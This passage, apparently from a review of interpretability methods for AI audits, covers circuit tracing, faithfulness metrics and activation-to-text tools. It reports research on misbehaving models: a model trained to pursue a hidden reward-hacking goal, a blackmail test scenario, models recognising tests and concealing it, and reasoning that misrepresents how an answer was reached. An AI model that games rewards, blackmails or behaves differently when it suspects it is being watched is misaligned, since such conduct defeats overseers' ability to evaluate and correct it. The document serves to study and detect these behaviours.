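where *e* is the activation vector that the edge carries and *L* is the output score, such as the logit difference. The gradient on the right measures how much *L* would change for a small change in *e*. Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 3) in the altered run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The score is (−2 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.1) = −1.2, so replacing the clean activation with the altered one should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

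The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves, which is often untrue. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched the results of real patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by their estimates recovered human-found circuits better than an automated search based on real patching did. A ranking can be useful even when the individual scores are wrong, as long as the important edges come near the top.

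Syed and colleagues recommend using the fast method first and then real patching on the edges that remain. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also propose the fast method as a first filter, but found two ways it overlooks components that matter. A slower check afterward cannot recover those components because the filter has already removed them.

Pruning turns the ranking into a circuit by keeping only the highest-scoring edges. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for the distinction between people and things. For example, a word like "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word like "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used a refined version of edge attribution on 500 such pairs for each of four open-weight models, then added edges in order of importance until patching those edges alone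 restored 85% of the gap between the two sentences. This took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

The same number of randomly chosen edges restored almost none of the gap, and repeating the search on different samples gave largely the same circuits. However, Punzo and colleagues had first discarded the sentence pairs that a model did not complete as intended, which made up at least half of the pairs for every model. The circuits therefore describe how the models make the distinction when they succeed, and an auditor who wanted to know why a model fails would need different examples.

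### Attribution graphs

Researchers can find that an edge between two MLPs matters a great deal without learning what information it carries. Looking at single neurons is only of limited help, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. The likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by building a substitute for the model out of features. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs:

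$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a* is the list of feature activations and *ŷ* is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output. The JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. The resulting description is sparse, with only about a hundred features active at each token, out of as many as 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Texas features in the Dallas example came from this transcoder.

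The best substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, although the easiest prompts had been left out. When researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore make two corrections to the substitute. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. On that prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original.

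These corrections also make the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs, and its edges are the influences between them. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can still remain, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes.

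A graph describes the substitute model, which can reach the same output as the original model through different computations. The last step is therefore to suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and compare the effect with what the graph predicts.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap because the graph can't explain why the model attends where it does. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so an attribution graph with fixed attention could show how "Mary" reaches the output but not why the model picked "Mary" over "John". In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, according to the list of papers in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Neuronpedia, a website for generating and exploring such graphs, has since added graphs with attention features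 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

### Tracing a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with reward models, which score replies. Marks and colleagues gave the model fictional documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself.

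Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using general text and the fictional documents but no conversations. They found a feature that responded almost exclusively to text about the biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each with and without the format of a chat with an assistant. The feature was active for all 100 in the chat format, but without that format it was active only for a request for a poem about Paris. The concept had apparently become part of how the model played the role of an assistant.

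A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers traced one particular reply to see which features contributed to it. When asked for a one-line poem, the model wrote one and then started another verse with "And now". In the attribution graph for the word "And", features for the chat format activated several features related to the biases. These bias-related features and poetry features together activated features for adding something to a finished text, which raised the score for "And".

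If this account is right, suppressing the bias features should make the extra verse less likely. When the researchers did this in the original model, the verse's probability fell from about 48% to about 12%. They repeated the test with a question about law schools. After listing the schools, the model urged the user in 42% of samples to call the emergency services if they saw a crime, and in 56% to vote. With the bias features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

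In a third conversation, the user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". Training had directly rewarded this bias. The graph showed a weak contribution from the bias features and a stronger one from unrelated cooking features. The model seems to have learned to recommend chocolate as a habit, although the goal still had some influence, since suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A probe for the bias feature would probably have given high scores in all three conversations, so a graph was needed to distinguish a reply that depended mainly on the hidden goal from one that depended mainly on habit.

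The researchers had considerable advantages over a real auditor. They knew the goal, and their transcoder had learned its features partly from documents that described the goal. An auditor who suspected nothing would have had to notice one odd feature among 10 million.

### What people still do by hand

For activation patching, a person must choose the behaviour, write the pairs of prompts and decide how to score the output. Attribution graphs don't need a second prompt, but they require more interpretation. Someone must label the features, sort them into groups, propose an explanation and choose interventions that could prove it wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

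Features are hard to label correctly because two that look alike can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and raised the scores of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green.

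Anthropic then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick the effective feature from ten groups of similar ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activated each feature. When it also saw the tokens each feature promoted and the feature's connections to later features, it scored 0.355. A label based on examples alone is therefore poor evidence of what a feature does to the output, and the added information helps only somewhat.

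Automation of circuit analysis has advanced quickly. Anthropic released software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but interpreting the graphs remained the bottleneck. *ADAG* (April 2026) described interpretation as ad hoc and requiring extensive work by researchers, and proposed a pipeline in which a language model both interprets a circuit and checks the interpretation.

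Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested a simpler approach in August. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, which can take a researcher one or two hours per graph. GPT-5 mini did it for 3 to 61 cents, depending on the graph's size. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the pipeline found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97, missed it in two, and in the last case the pruned graph did not contain it. Suppressing the groups it had found made the correct answer less likely, so the features in them contributed to the answer.

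Those questions are easy to annotate because researchers already know what the intermediate step should be. To search without a known answer, Patel and colleagues had the pipeline annotate graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and used another language model to pick ten for a person to read. In one of the two interesting ones, features for rivers were active before the model had written anything about water, apparently because it was going to name a river. All the experiments used one small model, Gemma-2-2B. The pipeline also ignored where features occurred and how they influenced one another, and its labels were too coarse to explain how the model did arithmetic.

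Other systems automate more of the investigation. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer plain-language questions about a model by following connections through its attribution graph. One task was to find out whether a probe relied on spurious features, which text-only comparisons can reveal only indirectly. On all three test tasks, the agents did at least about as well as specialised methods that did not use the graph. Matching those methods shows that the agents can extract useful information from a graph, but not that they needed the graph.

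It is also hard to tell whether an automated explanation is right. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has an agent investigate each component of a known circuit, and a language model then groups the components by function. The natural way to grade the result is against a published human explanation. For the indirect-object circuit, a language model may have read that explanation in training and could repeat it without learning anything from the experiments. Using a circuit that nobody has explained avoids this problem, but then there is no explanation to compare the result with.

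By late 2026, language models could do much of the labelling and grouping cheaply, and agents could carry out parts of an investigation. In most cases, people still chose what to investigate and judged whether the explanation was good enough to act on.

### Audits, investigations and live monitoring

Activation patching and edge attribution suit audits whose question can be framed as a comparison between two inputs. To learn how a model recognises a test, for example, an auditor could run it on two versions of a task, one with an obvious sign that it is artificial and one without, and patch activations between the two runs. In a large model, it is more practical to search with edge attribution and then use patching to confirm what the search finds.

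Attribution graphs are better suited to explaining a particular output, for instance after an incident, than to certifying that a model has no hidden goals, because each graph covers one token of one reply and may leave out the relevant mechanism. To investigate an output, investigators would need the saved model, the transcript and a transcoder trained on that model. Training a transcoder is expensive, but it can be reused in many investigations.

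As far as published work shows, none of these methods yet runs as a live monitor. Patching would need a suitable altered version of every input. A 500-token reply would need 500 attribution graphs, and automated annotation alone would cost $25 at five cents per graph. A graph also has no threshold for raising an alarm, so a separate step has to decide whether to raise one. *CodeCircuit* (2026) is a step towards this, as it tries to infer from attribution graphs whether code written by a language model is correct. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in the graphs that reveal when a model's written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer. They had found one case in which the model worked backwards from a user's hint while appearing to solve a maths problem, but left the search for a general pattern to future work.

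A more practical option is to use circuit analysis to choose features for a monitor that needs less computation. Reading a single transcoder feature takes one weighted sum and a threshold, much like a linear probe, and an intervention can show beforehand that the feature affects the behaviour. Anthropic did something similar when it amplified several features related to desperation and found that only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Anthropic says this kind of analysis helps it focus its monitoring. Even a feature with a proven effect can be a poor signal to monitor. The bias feature in the hidden-goal model was active in all 100 test chats, so a monitor for it would have flagged every chat, whether or not the model was exploiting a bias.

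## When a circuit stops describing the behaviour

Researchers find a circuit using a particular set of prompts. Before relying on it, an auditor would want to know how much of the model's behaviour the circuit accounts for on those prompts, and whether it also accounts for the behaviour on other prompts. A faithfulness score measures only the first.

### Calculating faithfulness

To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit running and ablate everything else, which means replacing its activations with uninformative ones. They then compare the output score with those of the full model and a fully ablated model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

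$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the output score, *C* is the circuit alone, *G* is the full model and ∅ is the fully ablated model. In the sentence about Mary and John, suppose the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 3.5 for the full model, −3.5 for the fully ablated model and 2.1 for the circuit. The faithfulness is (2.1 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. A circuit that does better than the full model scores above 1, which can happen if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. One that does worse than the ablated model scores below 0.

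The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. Rai and colleagues take them from an altered prompt, but researchers can also use averages over many prompts, or zeros. With invented numbers, the same circuit might score as follows:

| Replacement activations | Fully ablated model | Circuit | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an altered sentence | −3.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
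| Averages over many sentences | 0 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

When the replacement activations come from an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink, the rest of the model still predicts a name, so the circuit only has to choose between the two names. Average activations favour neither name, which raises the baseline to 0 and lowers the faithfulness score even if the circuit performs as well as before. Setting activations to zero also removes constant contributions that the circuit's components normally receive, so the circuit may fail for reasons that have little to do with the task.

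Replacing activations with zeros can also make an explanation look better than it is. The commenter leogao made this point about sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as features, in the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how much of the model's predictive performance survives when they substitute its output for the original activations. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 10 with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 94% of the performance lost by using zeros. If a gentler ablation gave an error of 4, the figure would be 75%. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare with another study's, without knowing the ablation.

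### Testing a circuit on variants of its task

Circuit studies usually assume that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small and two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, simple addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in each of several boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of them.

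The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. One variant of the Mary and John task has three people instead of two. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then tested each circuit on new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

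| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task, and the sequence circuits transferred every time. A failure can also be small, because any shortfall larger than the noise counts. But some failures were large. In the Qwen model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

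When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other's prompts.

Comparing the circuits' edges is a poor substitute for running this test. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. An auditor who found an overlap of about 0.55 could not tell whether a circuit would work on the new variant.

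The animacy circuits of Punzo and colleagues seem much more stable. Circuits found from three random samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 on the same measure, and each model's circuit was 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than one made of randomly chosen edges. This comparison is easier to pass than the "dead salmon" tests, because nobody had searched for the best random edges, but the gap is much too large to be luck.

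These results are compatible with Rai and colleagues' because the two studies varied different things. Every animacy prompt follows the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the", so a new sample changes the nouns and verbs but keeps the sentence structure and the choice between a person and a thing. High overlap between samples shows that 500 sentence pairs are enough to identify a circuit for this template. It doesn't show that the model uses the same circuit for sentences of another form. When Punzo and colleagues tried related animacy tasks, the circuits transferred unevenly across datasets and models. Likewise, every new sample of questions about the first item in a list might produce almost the same circuit, and that circuit might still fail on questions about the eighth item.

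Repeating the search on new samples can help an auditor spot a circuit that depends on a few odd examples. But the circuit's description should include the kinds of prompt researchers have tested it on. "The circuit for recalling items from a list" would have been too broad a name for the Qwen circuit.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A single faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. On the Llama model, the results were:

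| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model apparently handles the tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixed data does at least as well as both of them. Of its edges, 28% are in both earlier circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms, and the researchers knew only because they had mixed the data themselves. An auditor who collected examples of deceptive replies and traced one circuit for all of them could likewise mistake several mechanisms for one.

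The same experiment shows that different circuits for the same behaviour can be equally faithful. The addition circuit and the mixed circuit are the same size and both score 0.92 on addition, but they share only 43% of their edges. The shared edges may account for most of that score, with the rest contributing little to addition. Faithfulness scores can't confirm this because they measure the performance of the whole circuit, which can include idle parts without scoring lower.

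Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits. Their method calculates edge-attribution scores for each example separately, groups examples with similar scores, and finds one circuit per group. It doesn't need labels showing which variant each example came from. In their tests, the groups' circuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness, as expected if the model used a different mechanism for each group. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses, so someone still has to check whether each one corresponds to a real mechanism.

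Circuits built from learned features also vary because the features depend on how researchers extract them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recounts that by 2024 or 2025, teams mapping the same model were reporting different results, and features that had looked precise were turning out to be vague. A feature that researchers had taken to mean "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

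### What the substitute model leaves out

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. In 2024, Bushnaq tried to express this gap for sparse autoencoders in terms of training compute. Inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer usually worsened the model's predictions to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that spans many layers needs substitutes at all of them, which could worsen the predictions further. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. The comparison predates the cross-layer transcoders used in recent attribution graphs, so its numbers don't apply to them directly.

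An attribution graph includes error nodes that make its output match the model's by construction, so the match is not evidence that the graph explains the output. If much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, the most important step may be hidden in them. Interventions on the original model can show that a traced path matters, but not that the graph includes every path that matters.

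### A test on a known mechanism

Researchers can see how misleading a graph might be by comparing it with a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had partly worked out how the model produces such a number. Certain neurons in its MLPs lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

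Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. The substitute model built from it had a token accuracy of 59%, in line with Anthropic's results on other models. The researchers made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the top ten answers. They then varied the starting year across the century and calculated how each feature would change the score of every possible ending.

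The most influential features did favour later years, as the known mechanism would suggest, but many of them behaved differently from the neurons in the original study:

- One raised the scores of years after 12, and especially after 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790.
- One affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14, and another only for 11.
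- One, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, favoured small numbers over large ones, the opposite of what the task requires.
- One favoured even endings after odd starting years. It also responded to text where an opposite comes next, such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire considers this a successful replication, and the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. But someone who didn't already know the mechanism might have described a collection of special cases instead of a general rule for comparing years. The transcoder may have split one calculation into many narrow pieces, or GPT-2 may be messier than it appeared in the earlier study. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because it relies on the features' calculated contributions to the answer and not on interventions in GPT-2. For some features, those contributions were inconsistent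 with the texts that activated the feature most strongly, and Goodfire could not explain why.

Because the features are so narrow, a graph for one prompt may also reveal little about the next. A feature that affects the answer only when the starting year is 11 would be irrelevant to a graph for a war that began in 1790, and Goodfire suspects that many similar features handle other years. Choosing features using several prompts might remove distractions and give a cleaner circuit.

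This problem could change an audit's conclusion. If an auditor had traced only the hidden-goal model's reply about soup, which came mostly from habit, they might have decided that the goal had little influence on the model.

### How much understanding to aim for

Many researchers once hoped to avoid such gaps by reverse-engineering models almost completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this aim as its main strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, December 2025). The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks researchers can test today. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

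In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given at the same time, Nanda (2025) attributes much of the change to two experiences. One was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. The researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from believing it was in a test, which made the tests informative again, and it didn't require a detailed account of how the model recognised tests.

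The DeepMind team spent most of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it tried to improve how well autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It then began to judge them on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but linear probes and simple additions to the activations worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

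In the same post, the team therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. Circuit analysis would be justified only where simpler methods had failed. Nanda still allows for research driven by curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced something true and useful. He also sees a role for detailed investigation after an apparent incident. For example, if a model inserted a security vulnerability into monitoring code, developers would need strong evidence about whether it was confused or had acted deliberately.

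Critics of this approach worry about its use of practical tasks as stand-ins for the problems researchers care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's post, objects that the post briefly recommends challenging one's own tasks but gives no procedure for noticing when a task has stopped tracking its goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that an improved score can become the only recognised form of progress. White-box research then has to compete with black-box methods that avoid the extra work of using activations, so work that improves understanding but not a score may be abandoned. Both objections are reasonable, although the DeepMind team's experience with autoencoders shows that research without a practical test can also drift for months.

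Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey explained in December 2026 that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

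Lindsey's first reasons concern the needs of safety work more than any failure of circuit analysis. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring its activations more urgent. Anthropic has also had to investigate real cases in which its models attacked other people's systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its situation led to the decision. Methods for tracing causes could help answer these questions even if nobody ever fully maps the model.

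Two months before Anthropic's announcement, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that full understanding may be much closer than the field believes. Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who wrote it and who helped found this line of research, calls the argument a working hypothesis. It challenges the main reason for using substitute models, which is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, known as superposition. The most famous apparent example was a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

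Cammarata now believes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's uninterpretable neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. After later design improvements, with size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

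Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons expanding from one concept to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have thought its uses were unrelated.

The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata distinguishes a neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, because they can have different roles. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one role and on how weak an activation has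 to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata warns against treating them as precise, but reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises other evidence from a companion post by Goodfire. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the prediction error by just 2.9%. Automatically written explanations of neurons also predicted when those neurons would be active. The reviewer praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

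Other researchers are less convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His estimate may be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them work together to produce an answer. Even the unexplained 2% to 4% could matter to an auditor, since in a model with a million neurons it would amount to 20,000 to 40,000 neurons.

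If Cammarata is right, researchers could build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons and avoid the errors a transcoder introduces. They would still have to find which neurons matter for a behaviour and whether the same ones matter when the prompt changes. Rai and colleagues' circuits consisted of the model's own attention heads and MLPs, and most of them still failed to transfer fully between variants of a task.

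## Translating activations into text for audits

A probe tests only for the property its training labels define, so an auditor has to know what to look for before building one. Tracing a circuit also starts from a behaviour that someone has chosen to explain. Auditors often don't know what to look for. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and nobody knew why. A probe could have tested whether the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, but someone would have had to think of that explanation first.

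Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated a model's activations into English. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This persistence suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

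### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser describes an activation vector in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training has four steps, which repeat many times:

1. The researchers run the original model on ordinary text and record the residual stream at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up the network.
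2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the recorded vector in place of one token's embedding. It writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads the description and produces a vector.
4. The squared distance between the two vectors is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that gave the smallest errors.

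The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{mean of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of all the vectors. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

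A high score doesn't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without this stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning.

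According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an NLA uses ordinary English in place of the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also reads activations and writes English, but it answers the auditor's questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced the term for a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune on about a million examples. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one graphics processor. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard examples include questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the recorded activations. Every example needs a known answer, so an oracle must generalise from questions that researchers could check to questions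 about a model's beliefs.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a typical use of the oracle. The researchers ask it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and compare the scores it gives to the two answers. They then repeat the question with the options reversed, in case the oracle is biased towards whichever comes last.

Direct questions suit an auditor who already has a suspicion, but the oracle can guess an answer from the question itself. In oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. An oracle can also infer the likely surrounding text and answer from that, in which case a person with the transcript could do as well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites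 tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check, and reports that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether it is right. A "no" is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words, a distinction central to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

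In one safety test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. However, the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On a sample of 186 descriptions, its judgements matched those of two of the researchers 97% of the time.

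Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model recognised 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding as tests, but never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

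Because nobody can directly observe what the model believes, the researchers made three changes that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly.

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use real conversations instead of tests | Lower | Low, though 2 of 50 internal coding sessions were flagged (both were about designing evaluations) |
| Push the activations towards or away from "being tested" | Higher or lower | As expected on all six evaluations |
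| Rewrite test prompts to sound more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

The first and third changes alter the text as well as the model's likely beliefs, so an NLA that only picked up exam-like wording from the activations would pass both checks. The second is more informative, although the direction came from comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with one that did not. Together, the checks are good evidence that the readings track something about tests in the activations, but weaker evidence that it is a belief.

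The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because checking more than 50 tokens would have raised them. The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than suspicion appeared in the model's written output, and even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

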